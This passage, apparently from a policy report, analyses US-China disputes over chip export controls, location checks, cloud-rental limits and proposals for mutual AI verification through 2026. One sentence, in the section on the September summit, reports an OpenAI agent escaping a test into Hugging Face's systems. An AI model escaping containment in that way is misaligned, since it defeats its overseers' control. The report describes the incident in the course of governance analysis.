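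News coverage nevertheless linked the H200 to the earlier "back door" dispute. The Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News asked in its headline whether Nvidia would cause another such dispute in China. Both it and TRT World mentioned the CAC's questions to Nvidia when covering the H200 decision, and both reported doubts that Beijing would let companies buy the chip. A Taiwanese headline does not represent the views of Chinese officials, but it shows that the suspicion raised in July had already spread to the next chip on offer.

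### The licence conditions

BIS set out the terms in its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which took effect on 15 January. BIS would now consider licence applications case by case, instead of presuming refusal, for chips with a total processing performance (a score that reflects computing speed) below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second.

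| Subject | What BIS required | What BIS would learn |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | An independent laboratory with its headquarters in the United States tests a sample from each shipment there before export | Whether the chips match the performance the exporter declared |
| Volume | Shipments to China and Macau stay at or below 50% of the number of the same chip shipped to American customers for domestic use | How many the exporter has sold in the United States |
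| American supply | Exports do not delay American orders or take factory capacity from them | The state of the exporter's supplies |
| Customer checks | The Chinese buyer screens its customers and prevents unauthorised remote use | The buyer's screening and physical security procedures |
| Remote users | The applicant lists remote users who are in China, Macau or six other countries, or whose parent company is based there | Who would use the chips from a distance |

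Washington would learn the most from the list of remote users. A Chinese cloud company rents chips mostly to Chinese customers, so the list could name a large share of its customers. The buyer would have to give the names to the exporter, which would pass them to BIS. BIS also said it would routinely confirm what applicants certified, "using any methods it deems appropriate".

BIS's conditions did not include location checks or any control built into the chip. The laboratory tests would do little to answer the CAC's concerns, because they were meant to confirm the exporter's description of the chip's capabilities and no laboratory under Chinese control could take part. A laboratory chosen by both governments could also have looked for undisclosed functions.

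These terms differed from verification of an agreement because they limited China's supply and the United States accepted no limit on its own AI in return. Passing the checks could give a Chinese buyer access to a chip below the frontier, but it could not raise the limit. If American customers had received 600,000 H200s, China could have received at most 300,000. BIS said the conditions were meant to keep China's advanced computing capabilities from exceeding those of the United States. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the agency, said in its press release that controlled sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". The rule also kept the presumption of refusal for Chinese-owned data centres in other countries.

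### Why few chips were sold

*A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026), a memo from the American think tank IST, cites an estimate that the policy would let Chinese companies buy just under a million H200s. This would be more than twice the number of comparable chips that Chinese factories were expected to make in 2026. But in mid-May, The Next Web's *Trump leaves Beijing saying he and Xi talked AI guardrails* reported that no H200s had reached the roughly ten Chinese companies that Washington had cleared to buy up to 75,000 each.

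The United States caused part of the delay. Trump announced the sales in December, BIS wrote the rule in January, and the clearances The Next Web describes came only shortly before his May summit with Xi, so the lack of deliveries a few days later is weak evidence of whether the companies still wanted the chips. Exporters also had to show that American customers would not wait longer, and they had to send chips made in Taiwan through a laboratory in the United States, which Tang and Tran explain let Washington collect its 25% as a tariff.

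Chinese officials had created obstacles of their own. Tang and Tran describe reports that Beijing approved imports selectively, sometimes required buyers to purchase Chinese chips as well under a "70:30" ratio, and warned companies against buying foreign chips unless they really needed them. On 13 January, two days before the American rule took effect, Bloomberg's *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US* (Roy, 2026) reported that Trump's AI adviser David Sacks said China was "rejecting" the H200. Sacks was not a neutral source, since he spoke for the government offering the chip. But the date makes it unlikely that the detailed licence conditions caused the first Chinese resistance.

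The reported Chinese measures look mostly like support for domestic chipmakers, since a purchase ratio would apply even to a foreign chip that engineers had proved free of tracking. Tang and Tran suggest that Beijing may want the H200 temporarily, to relieve the shortage of computing power while Chinese factories expand. This would explain why officials neither banned the chip nor let companies buy it freely.

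Monitoring may have strengthened the case for caution. Tang and Tran argue that stricter customer checks raise counterintelligence concerns and encourage countries to rely on their own computing power. They also argue that each added layer of monitoring can shorten the time American companies have to influence Chinese AI. Their argument is based on incentives, not on statements by Chinese officials. Still, it is easy to see why a security agency would object to a Chinese cloud company's customer list going to the US Commerce Department.

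The United States was also asking buyers for sensitive information without an agreed way to confirm it. Tang and Tran point out that companies could move chips after import or hide the real user behind a shell company. BIS still needed Beijing's permission to inspect a site in China.

### Congress and the Chinese reply

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Chip Security Act in March 2026. Asianet Newsable reports that supporters linked the bill to smuggling and to a committee report accusing the Chinese developer DeepSeek of using restricted Nvidia chips. It also reports that the Commerce Department would study further safeguards against misuse and theft, so some form of the study that had alarmed critics seems to have survived the changes proposed in July 2025. John Moolenaar, who chairs the committee on China, described the bill as a way to protect American technology and limit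 China's access to computing power, and did not present location checks as something China might one day share.

On 22 April the Foreign Affairs Committee approved several more bills on AI, chips and export controls. The most important for Beijing was the MATCH Act, which would let the United States impose its own controls on chipmaking equipment if allied countries did not restrict sales of it to China within a set period. The bill would also require licences for servicing machines already in China. Micron, whose products the CAC had restricted in 2023, was a leading supporter of the bill.

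MOFCOM responded that the bills, if enacted, would "severely undermine the international economic and trade order" and promised to "decisively take necessary measures" to protect Chinese companies. Chinese officials summoned American diplomats to complain about the MATCH Act, according to a person briefed on the exchange who was cited in a Reuters report carried by TimesLIVE. The Chinese embassy in Washington also called in representatives of the American chip industry.

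In its quoted reply, MOFCOM addressed the bills as a group and made no separate argument about tracking. Chinese officials' reported efforts concentrated on the equipment bill, the MATCH Act, which would harm China's chipmakers more directly than a location check. This suggests that officials worried more that spring about being denied equipment than about tracking. However, the Reuters report was about the MATCH Act, so it would be expected to include less about any complaints over the Chip Security Act.

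### The decree of 13 April

Nine days before the votes, Premier Li Qiang's government had published State Council Decree 835, a set of rules against foreign laws that reach into China's affairs. The rules cover foreign measures that violate international law and basic international norms and harm China's sovereignty, security or development, or the rights of its citizens and organisations, according to Xinhua's *China issues rules on countermeasures against foreign states' unlawful extraterritorial jurisdiction* (2026). MOFCOM could already block foreign measures under earlier rules. The new decree ranks higher and lets several ministries act together, according to Morrison Foerster (2026), an American law firm.

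Foreign organisations that promote such a measure or take part in it may be placed on a "malicious entity list". Han Kun's guide for foreign banks (2026) lists the possible penalties, including entry bans, frozen assets, and restrictions on doing business with Chinese companies or receiving data from them. The decree also applies to organisations inside or outside China that carry out such a measure or help to. Chinese authorities can forbid compliance with the measure, and companies may face lawsuits or criminal liability.

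The decree's categories are broad enough to cover a company that runs location checks. Officials would first have to decide that the American requirement was improper. They could argue that it interferes with normal trade between China and third countries, as MOFCOM said of the Diffusion rule in January 2025. A company that ran the checks for BIS and reported chips used by Chinese customers could then count as taking part, and one that had lobbied for the requirement could count as promoting it. A Chinese data centre that installed the software or handed over its customer list might count as helping to carry it out.

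A listing could also stop the checks from working in China. If officials barred Chinese organisations from sending data to the listed company, a data centre could not lawfully let its chips reply to the company's servers. Chips would then stop replying because of Chinese law, and an American investigator could no longer treat a missing reply as a sign of smuggling.

Nvidia's optional software from December 2025 fit the decree's definition less well because no American law required customers to use it. A compulsory check would fit much better, so Beijing could use the decree to punish American enforcement. The decree still leaves room for mutual verification, because a check that Beijing had accepted in an agreement would be hard to describe as a violation of international law.

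Beijing has shown that it will use these powers. Reed Smith, another law firm, reports that MOFCOM followed the decree with its first blocking order against US sanctions, and Debevoise (2026) notes that the decree supplements existing authority to retaliate against foreign companies. But listing Nvidia would put at risk the chips and software updates that many Chinese developers still depended on. Beijing could more easily carry out the threat against a specialist tracking company or an American laboratory than against Nvidia.

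## What Chinese experts would let the United States check, May to September 2026

Donald Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. He and Xi Jinping agreed to restart government talks on AI, which had lapsed after a single round in Geneva two years earlier. Around the time of the visit, several Chinese foreign-policy specialists published essays on how the two countries could cooperate on AI risks. These essays are better evidence of which checks Chinese experts might accept in an agreement than earlier Chinese comment on chip tracking, which was mostly a response to American export controls.

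They offered to exchange warnings, testing methods and promises about the most dangerous uses of AI. They would not let Washington write the rules alone or inspect the inner workings of Chinese models. None of them proposed counting chips or measuring training runs. Chinese support for such checks came from computer scientists in a separate series of meetings.

### The agreement in Beijing

Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesperson, confirmed the new dialogue on 19 May, as Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* reports. He said the two countries, as major AI powers, should work together on AI development and governance, but he gave no agenda. The White House had made no formal announcement by then.

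Most of the detail came from Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, who told CNBC that the two sides would set up a protocol on best practices to keep "non-state actors", such as criminals and terrorists, from getting the most powerful models. Trump was less definite, telling Fox News that it was hard to agree on guardrails "when we are competing with each other".

Checks on computing power would be of very little use under Bessent's protocol, because both governments would promise to keep models away from third parties and neither would limit its own AI. Measuring a training run helps show whether a developer stayed under a limit, but not whether a thief has copied the finished model.

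Xie Feng, China's ambassador in Washington, seemed to want a broader agenda. Before the summit he said the two countries should "check brakes before setting off", according to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* (2026), an issue of AI Safety in China, a newsletter from the Beijing organisation Concordia AI. The newsletter also summarised expert essays that appeared around the visit. It cautioned that the essays did not represent official policy, but said it thought they helped to shape debate in China.

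### Xiao Qian and Sun Chenghao

Xiao and Sun work at Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS), which has held 14 rounds of unofficial talks on AI with the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, since October 2019. In June 2026 CISS published Xiao, Sun and colleagues' *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S*, a collection of essays that draws on those talks. CISS also does research for China's foreign, science and finance ministries. Its scholars therefore know the American debate and have some access to officials.

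Xiao, the centre's deputy director, wrote on 12 May that a "sweeping cooperation framework" was unrealistic and recommended cooperating in narrow areas where the two countries face the same risk. They could share technical knowledge about evaluating the safety of AI systems, agree on terms, work through hypothetical crises together or in parallel, and set up a way to communicate about AI incidents.

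Xiao's main argument for the incident channel is that an AI failure may look like an attack. If an autonomous system in one country damaged a network in the other, the victim's government might not be able to tell a malfunction from a deliberate act, and might retaliate. A quick explanation could prevent that, but the victim's government would have to take it on trust, because Xiao does not propose a way to confirm it.

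Sun, a fellow at the centre, published his proposals on 11 and 12 May. They build on the November 2024 understanding between Xi and Joe Biden that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Sun wants Britain, France and Russia to adopt the same principle and suggests extending it to other strategic weapons. He also wants China and the United States to go through nuclear systems step by step, from deployment to the decision to fire, and agree on red lines at the points of greatest risk. He considers a complete ban on AI in nuclear command and communications unrealistic.

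In the June collection, Sun writes that nuclear weapons are too sensitive for much mutual transparency in the near term, and that verification problems and a lack of trust in arms control make dialogue even harder. He is the only one of these experts who discusses verifying an arms agreement, and he treats it as an obstacle without suggesting how to overcome it.

An opinion article of 18 May in the state magazine Beijing Review (2026) went further than Sun, calling for a ban on combining nuclear weapons with autonomous systems and for special channels to manage the risks of unmanned craft. Checks on computing power would do little to enforce Sun's red lines or this ban, because software that advises a nuclear commander could run on a few ordinary chips.

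### Cai Cuihong's conditions

*Shared safety responsibility* (Cai, 2026) gave the most detailed account of what China would refuse. China Daily published it on 14 May, during Trump's visit. Cai is a professor of American studies at Fudan University in Shanghai and deputy director of its Center for Global AI Innovative Governance.

She expects the United States to keep its power over key technologies and international rules. She says China will refuse to be "folded passively" into systems that Washington alone defines for assessing risks, reviewing technology or judging compliance. She wants cooperation to be reciprocal, have clear boundaries and remain open to other countries, especially poorer ones.

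Reciprocal cooperation, as Cai describes it, could cover quite a lot. The two governments could compare how they classify risks, report safety incidents and evaluate models. They could exchange methods for red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses, and for detecting deepfakes. Cai would also support compatible formats for evaluations. But she would not let one country's own test results serve as an international standard of compliance. She also rejects using safety evaluation as an excuse for "intrusive audits" that would expose a model's weights, the data behind it or its "core engineering parameters". (Model weights are the numbers that a system learns in training, and anyone who copies them has the system.)

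Cai's objection to one-sided standards would not apply to rules that both governments wrote and applied to each other, but her objection to audits would, because it concerns what an inspector gets to see. She does not say whether that objection also covers checks on computing power. A signed total of a chip's operations reveals neither the weights nor the training data, so she might accept one. But "core engineering parameters" could include the number of chips in a training run and how long they ran, which AI companies often keep secret.

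Cai warns that AI security should not become "an all-purpose justification" for treating civilian AI, open-source models, cloud services, scientific exchange or the movement of skilled people as national security matters. Although she does not mention any American cloud rule, her warning would cover proposals to make cloud providers identify Chinese customers and report them to Washington.

Chinese developers have a practical reason to worry about such rules. Alvin Graylin concluded from conversations at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai in July 2026 that China's most advanced training still relied largely on Nvidia Blackwell-class chips, which developers reached through partners outside China (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026, *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*). A cloud provider's customer records would be useful evidence of whether a Chinese company had kept to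 a training limit, but they would also show Washington how the company obtained computing power it could not buy at home.

Cai objects to using security to justify everything, so her wording leaves some room for a narrow rule. A duty to record very large training runs, applied equally to American and Chinese customers, would be much easier to defend to her than a blacklist.

In an interview on 12 August, in Guancha.cn's *The Evolution of U.S. Technology Policy toward China* (2026), she said that technologies related to core model capability, training data, advanced chips and military uses were unlikely to become a focus of cooperation in the near term. She favored subjects that did not require either side to open up its most sensitive technology. She suggested common methods for testing whether a model contains malicious code, makes biological or chemical weapons easier to build, or departs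 from human objectives while carrying out a task. She said the two governments could also agree not to use AI to attack hospitals, power grids or nuclear facilities, and to notify each other of serious model failures.

Her remark about chips was a forecast, not a refusal. It concerned cooperation on the technology itself, which differs from letting another government count chips or read a meter. Still, she grouped advanced chips with military uses, and nothing in the interview suggests that she saw them as a way to build trust.

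### The CICIR essay

The China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR), a think tank with long-standing ties to the Ministry of State Security, published an essay on 13 May. According to AI Safety in China, the essay presents AI as an area where the two countries need "constructive strategic stability". It cites the International AI Safety Report, an assessment by a large group of independent experts, and gives Anthropic's Mythos model as an example of rapidly growing capabilities.

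CICIR researchers warn that a loss of control over AI could cause nuclear, biological, financial and social crises. They argue that only China and the United States have the capacity, resources and influence to lead other countries towards effective rules. The newsletter's summary of their essay mentions no mechanism, such as a hotline or an inspection. The essay is therefore mainly evidence that researchers close to the security services see loss of control as a shared problem. The ministry they have ties to had warned the public about back doors in foreign chips less than a year earlier, so their concern about AI does not show whether they would trust a check that relied on American hardware.

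### Chips and verification in the Tsinghua and Fudan papers

None of the five essays in the Tsinghua collection proposes checking chips, data centres or training runs. Xiao mentions competition over chips as one of the rivalries that crowd out discussion of safety. Lu Chuanying of Tongji University in Shanghai describes computing networks as part of China's approach to developing advanced AI. He also says the concentration of computing power in the United States makes ethical and security concerns worse, but suggests no way to monitor it.

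The authors do use the word "verify", in senses far from the inspection of an AI developer. Qi Haotian of Peking University wants a crisis channel with a narrow job, to "verify whether a dangerous AI-related anomaly is real, local, degraded, spoofed, or spreading". The two sides would quickly exchange a few facts:

- when the event happened and which sector it affected
- how confident they were about who caused it
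- any signs that someone had faked it
- what they had done to contain it

Cloud providers' records, which Qi does not mention, could help answer his question, because an AI agent that spread from one rented machine to another would leave traces in them. He says the two countries might one day share testing practices and safety information about algorithms, in a limited way, to reduce the risk of misjudging each other.

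Dong Ting, a fellow at CISS, writes about checking whether images and videos are genuine. She suggests that the two governments allow each other a few hours to consult before they respond politically to a suspicious recording. She also wants compatible labels for AI-generated content, so that each side could trace a video made with the other's tools.

By contrast, *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) discusses chips at length, but as a matter of trade and sovereignty. Three research assistants at Fudan's Center for Global AI Innovative Governance published it on 25 May. They write that the US requirement to send the H200 through the United States for testing increased Chinese fears of tampering and back doors. From Beijing's perspective, they add, accepting tests that only one side controls could amount to recognising Washington's authority over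 the rules of the supply chain.

The same Fudan authors call the chip issue the most "readily verifiable test of both sides' sincerity" in the AI talks. They mean that outsiders can see whether Washington relaxes its controls and whether sales go through. American researchers see chips as devices that can help to confirm what a Chinese developer is doing, while the Fudan authors see chip sales as a way for China to judge whether the United States means what it says about cooperation. They do not discuss using computing power to verify a limit on AI.

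A Chinese-language commentary from CISS on the restarted dialogue recommends starting with the misuse of AI and perhaps drawing up a voluntary "negative list" of unacceptable cyber activities. It describes the main obstacles as more political than technical and advises against new sanctions or technology restrictions before the talks. By that reasoning, a compulsory American tracking rule for exported chips would make an agreement harder to reach, even if the tracking were designed to reveal very little.

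### What the offers would reveal

Most of the proposals would give the other government information that its counterpart had chosen to provide.

| Proposal | Who made it | What the other government would learn |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting serious AI incidents | Xiao, Cai, Qi | What the reporting government decided to disclose |
| Exchanging evaluation methods | Xiao, Cai | How the other side tests models, though not necessarily the results |
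| Red lines for nuclear weapons | Sun, Cai | What the other side had promised |
| Crisis channels | Cai, Qi | The other side's account of an event as it unfolded |
| Joint or parallel exercises | Xiao | How the other side might react in a crisis |
| Compatible labels for AI-generated content | Cai, Dong | Which tool made an image or video |

Only Cai explicitly rejects anything, objecting to frameworks that Washington defines alone, audits of weights and training data, and the use of AI security to restrict cloud services. Nobody in the group mentions location checks, attestation, chip registers or totals of computing power.

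One reason for this silence is that nobody proposed a limit on training. Counting chips helps confirm that a country has kept to a cap, but these authors were trying to prevent nuclear accidents, cyberattacks and misuse by criminals. Incident reports and tests of finished models are more useful for that than a register of data centres. The silence is therefore weak evidence that they would oppose compute checks if their government were negotiating a cap.

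Such a cap seemed a long way off in mid-2026. Graylin's contacts in Shanghai told him that Chinese regulators cared mainly about information control and that leading laboratories treated safety as a matter of following government rules. He thought proposals to prevent a loss of control would make little progress, while joint work against cyber, biological and chemical misuse had better prospects. But Triolo, who attended the same conference, called Xi's remarks on safety there groundbreaking and thought Chinese institutions were starting to take such risks seriously.

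Several people at the laboratories also told Graylin that if safety were really Washington's priority, it would make more computing power available, because developers who are short of chips are more likely to skimp on testing. The argument is partly self-serving, since they wanted the chips for other reasons too. It also shows how unwelcome an offer to meter Chinese computing would be if the United States did not relax its chip controls at all.

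In the same conversations, several Chinese contacts supported an international standard for safety evaluation, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and possibly linked to the United Nations. Graylin, who does not name them, says they raised the idea without prompting. They were talking about how to test models, so their support does not show that they wanted inspectors in data centres, even though IAEA inspectors keep account of nuclear material much as an AI inspector might keep account of chips.

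They also doubted that the United States would honour an agreement. Their most frequent request was for Washington to take Chinese companies off its sanctions and export-control lists. Graylin thinks a trial removal of a few companies, a shared vocabulary for incidents and a jointly recognised set of tests would give the two countries something to verify without requiring trust. He compares this to the 1972 agreement in which the American and Soviet navies, still adversaries, accepted rules to avoid incidents at sea. Sceptics object that such steps would require little of Beijing, while Chinese companies taken off the lists would gain real capability. Graylin agrees with them about Beijing's motives but thinks the steps would still improve on the present situation.

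### Chinese scientists who support verification

Dong Ting goes further in a separate essay, *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, which asks Chinese, American and other scientists to work together on "verifiable safety". They could decide which capabilities to test, what evidence to require before a developer releases a system, and how independent checkers could work "without exposing model weights or trade secrets". Dong does not expect verification to take politics out of technology, since somebody must still decide where to draw the red lines and who supplies the test data.

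Dong's condition about weights and trade secrets is close to Cai's, but Dong treats it as a requirement a check must meet, while Cai treats it as a reason to refuse one. Attestation has a similar aim, but the evidence Dong describes would come from tests of what a system can do.

Computer scientists had already called for more than tests of models. The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) bring senior Chinese and Western researchers together to agree on joint statements. In Beijing in March 2024, they asked governments to register large training runs. Six months later, in Venice, they agreed on the *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024), which calls for independent audits and more research on verification.

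The Venice statement lists mechanisms built into AI chips as one possible method of verification, alongside independent audits and software records. The signatories also foresee that states might eventually check one another's declarations of large training runs. The statement is the clearest support from Chinese scientists for the idea that chips could help verify an agreement, and it is unrelated to export controls.

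However, they supported only research into such methods and did not endorse a particular design or agree to let any government install one. They also signed before the Chip Security Act and the accusations against Nvidia had made tracking a political issue in China. The dialogues continued, and China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* (2026) describes a session on AI deception in Shanghai in July 2025, days before the CAC summoned Nvidia. The Chinese participants may now be less comfortable naming chip mechanisms in a public statement.

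The best-known Chinese signatory is Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University, who signed the Oxford, Beijing and Venice statements, according to IDAIS. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* (2026) notes that Zhang Ya-Qin, also of Tsinghua, has joined Yao in signing statements on red lines. Neither man has formal authority to negotiate for China, but they could supply the technical knowledge and working relationships that official talks would need.

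Yao and his Tsinghua colleague Xue Lan also helped bring together the China AI Safety and Development Association, a network of institutes launched in February 2025. Two institutes attached to the industry ministry are among its members, and their staff would be obvious people to consult about a register of computing power. Xue is the founding dean of a Tsinghua institute that the foreign ministry relies on for AI expertise. The scientists are therefore closer to government than most Western academics who sign open letters. This helps them bring ideas to officials, but it also makes it hard for foreigners to tell whether they are speaking for themselves.

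Yao, Xue, Zhang and Zhou Bowen, who directs the Shanghai AI Laboratory, also sat on the steering committee for *Singapore Consensus 2026* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026), an international report on AI safety research. The report's participants met on 18 and 19 May, three days after Trump left Beijing. The committee members took part as individuals, so their names on the report do not commit their institutions or the Chinese government.

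In a speech in Shanghai on 17 July, Xi called for "technological monitoring, early warning and emergency response systems" to keep AI under human control. The quotation comes from *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a list compiled by MIRI, an American institute that warns of extinction from advanced AI. The quoted passage does not specify who would monitor whom. It could allow for foreign monitoring, but a system run entirely by Chinese regulators would also satisfy it.

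MIRI also quotes Zhang Jun, then China's ambassador to the United Nations, who told the Security Council in 2023 that humanity must be able "to press the stop button at critical moments". Two years later, Chinese critics of Nvidia objected to a possible stop button under American control. The two positions are consistent if Beijing cares mainly about who controls the button.

### Who would negotiate for China

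The foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania led the Chinese side at the 2024 Geneva talks, where Chinese officials objected to American controls on AI chips. The same department may not run the new dialogue. In mid-2026, Asia Society still considered the lead body undecided on both sides, and argued that each government's choice would show how it understood the problem.

Bessent had the most prominent role on the American side because the dialogue grew out of the trade negotiations he led. Vice Premier He Lifeng was the senior Chinese official in those negotiations. If He's team also took charge of AI, any proposal to monitor computing power would probably be discussed alongside chip sales and sanctions lists, where Chinese officials already associate such monitoring with efforts to deny China technology. The Chinese foreign ministry's arms-control department has more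 experience with agreements that include inspections. But Asia Society doubts that an arms-control framework would suit the testing and release of commercial AI models, because so much money depends on them.

The leaders had chips in mind in May but reached no agreement on them. The US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer, said export controls were "not a major topic", while Trump first said the subject had not come up and then said it had, according to the Fudan paper. Trump also said China had not approved purchases of the H200 because it wanted to develop its own chips.

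No single Chinese body could easily carry out an agreement on compute checks. Asia Society says the foreign ministry lacks the rank, budget and technical staff to direct the agencies that manage AI. The industry ministry has better information about data centres, and the CAC has the authority to block a chip on security grounds. The CAC also reports through a Party commission that includes Cai Qi, one of Xi's closest aides, so its threat assessments are likely to reach the top leadership quickly. A warning about back doors could therefore reach them before a diplomat's proposal for mutual checks.

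The United States has a similar problem. The government centre that knows most about testing advanced models has no power to regulate them, and the security agencies with more authority were not set up to evaluate AI. The two governments could agree in principle to verify a limit even though neither has a body with both the expertise and the authority to do it.

### The September summit

Xi made a return visit to Washington in late September. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reports that the White House published the results on 25 September. According to the White House, the two sides agreed to call AI "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, and to hold a dialogue on its risks and benefits. The next meeting would take place by November, when Shenzhen was to host the Asia-Pacific leaders' summit. The two sides would also set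 up a communication channel for serious incidents.

Both governments confirmed the incident channel the next day, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). They also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications. The summit produced no major breakthroughs, CBS News reported, but analysts valued the new working groups as a way to keep disputes from escalating.

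Neither account mentions a limit on AI that would need verifying, or a way to verify one. The agreed channel is close to what Xiao, Cai and Qi recommended in the spring. It was probably the easiest of their proposals to accept, because it gives neither government access to the other's chips, models or customers and doesn't require either to admit that its own AI is dangerous.

The channel might handle incidents like one in July, when, according to the CISS commentary, an OpenAI agent escaped from a test into the systems of Hugging Face, an American platform for sharing AI models. An open model from the Chinese company Zhipu reportedly helped contain it. If the agent had reached a Chinese network, officials in Beijing would have had to decide very quickly whether to believe an American explanation.

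Berkowitz notes that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other. A government that received a notice could ask for the records of the computers involved, but the reported terms did not require the other side to provide them.

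## Cloud licences and compulsory location checks, November and December 2026

The incident channel that Trump and Xi agreed in September gives neither government information about the other's computing power. In November the United States began collecting such information unilaterally. A Commerce Department rule now requires chip sellers to find out which foreign data centres rent computing power to Chinese companies, and Nvidia has told specialist cloud providers outside the United States to run software that reports where their chips are. Chinese officials protested the day after the rule was announced, but their protests were about lost access to chips and the reach of American law.

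### The limit on rented computing power

Chinese companies had been renting advanced AI chips abroad that they could not buy. After the United States tightened its chip controls, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand rose into the top ten importers of these chips, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), and data centres in the region sold computing time to customers in China. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* reports that Tencent has a deal with the American company Oracle to lease 100,000 chips in Southeast Asia, and that ByteDance and Alibaba are pursuing similar leases. It puts China's supply of AI chips in 2026 at up to 3.5 million and demand at far above 5 million.

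It was unclear whether these rentals were legal. A BIS rule of October 2023 barred exports of advanced chips to third countries "for an entity" headquartered in China, but it did not specify whether renting out computing time counted. The law firm WilmerHale recalls in *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) that BIS had advised that providing computing capacity was outside its rules, because the provider ships nothing to the user. BIS now maintains that the 2023 wording always covered rentals where a Chinese company is the main user of a data centre.

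This reinterpretation could worry a Chinese negotiator as much as a cloud company. Two governments that agree to count computing power must also agree on what to include, and BIS has just changed how it interprets its own text after companies had built data centres under the old interpretation.

BIS's *Advancing national security through technology leadership and vigilant export controls* (2026) dates the new rule's publication to 19 November, and it took effect the same day. The rule adds a numerical limit. According to the law firms, a company needs a licence to export advanced chips or servers, or to transfer them within a foreign country, if it knows they are going to a data centre that gives companies from certain countries access to more than 12,000,000 "aggregate total processing performance". The countries are China and 21 others under American arms embargoes, including Russia and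 Iran, as well as Macau. A subsidiary in Singapore counts as Chinese if its ultimate parent is headquartered in China.

A chip's total processing performance (TPP) is its peak speed multiplied by the number of bits in each operation, and the aggregate is the sum for all the chips. The National Law Review calculates that 758 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips, or 223 of its newer B300 chips, would exceed the limit. Tencent's lease from Oracle would be more than a hundred times the limit even if every chip were an H100.

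In 16-bit arithmetic, chips totalling 12,000,000 points can perform 7.5 × 10¹⁷ operations a second. At half that speed, they would perform about 3.2 × 10²⁴ operations in 100 days, roughly a thirtieth of the 10²⁶ reporting threshold in the revoked 2023 executive order. The allowance is therefore far too small for a frontier model.

The rule limits computing speed but not rental time. A customer who rents 700 H100s for a week and one who rents them for three years both stay under the limit, although the second can do about 150 times as much computing. To verify an agreement on training limits, inspectors would have to count the operations performed.

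The limit also applies only outside the United States. Chips in a Virginia data centre have never been exported, so the rule's terms do not cover a Chinese company that rents them. The abandoned 2024 proposal on cloud customers would have covered that company. The gap probably reflects the limits of export law more than any wish to have Chinese developers rent chips in the United States.

BIS made one narrow exception based on how the customer uses the computing power. Chinese companies may keep access above the limit for computing used exclusively for certain commercial recommender systems, which suggest videos or products, if someone files a notice with BIS. Here Washington allows a Chinese company large amounts of computing power because of what it is used for, which is the kind of condition an agreement on AI limits would contain.

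### What sellers must learn about a data centre's customers

BIS enforces the limit mainly through the companies that sell the chips. "Knowledge" in American export law includes being aware that something is highly probable. To show that it lacked knowledge, a seller must collect information about how the data centre checks its customers and be able to give it to BIS. Those checks must establish whether anyone in the embargoed countries directly or indirectly owns or controls a customer. If a data centre won't or can't answer, BIS will presume that the seller knew about the prohibited use unless the seller resolves the doubt before shipping.

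According to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026), the rule also requires a licence when a customer uses remote access to train or supply models for companies from the embargoed countries. Sellers may therefore have to ask customers about their models as well as their owners.

| Who has the duty | What they must find out or report | Who receives it |
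|---|---|---|
| Foreign data centre | Whether Chinese or other listed owners control its customers | The chip seller |
| Chip seller | The data centre's customer checks, kept on record | BIS, as evidence that the seller did not know of a prohibited use |
| Chip seller shipping without a licence | A warning that serving Chinese companies above the limit later will need one | The buyer |
| Companies using the exemption for American buyers in five countries | Monthly details of each transaction | BIS |
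| Data centre already serving Chinese companies above the limit | A licence application | BIS |

BIS would learn from these records which customers have Chinese owners and roughly how much capacity they can use. The records alone would not show how long those customers used the chips or whether they trained a large model. Verifying a training limit would need that usage data, and the ownership data would be almost useless for it.

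### Five countries and 90 days

BIS also imposed a licence requirement on sales of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the US government sees a high risk that chips will be diverted. Officials will judge applications case by case, considering how well each country's export controls work and how closely it cooperates with BIS on enforcement. This gives the five governments a reason to help American investigators. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) lists a separate requirement for the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for approved companies.

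Buyers with American headquarters are exempt in the five countries, provided that BIS receives monthly reports by the first business day of the following month. The reports list the parties and their ultimate parents, the destination, any further end users, and the product, its TPP, the quantity and the date. National Law Review describes no comparable exemption for Malaysian or Brazilian buyers.

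Data centres already serving Chinese companies above the limit have 90 days from 19 November, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence if they want to continue. That deadline falls about four weeks after public comments on the rule close. BIS will consider these applications case by case too. The rule therefore does not cut off every Chinese customer on that date, but each large rental will depend on an American official's decision.

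### Beijing's answers to the rule

Guo Jiakun, the foreign ministry spokesperson who had confirmed the AI dialogue in May, condemned the rule on 17 November. Global Times quotes him calling it "a typical act of economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction". Long-arm jurisdiction is Beijing's usual term for American laws that reach into other countries. Guo said the United States was interfering in China's normal trade and technological cooperation with others, and that the rule went against the common understandings between the two sides. He promised "necessary measures".

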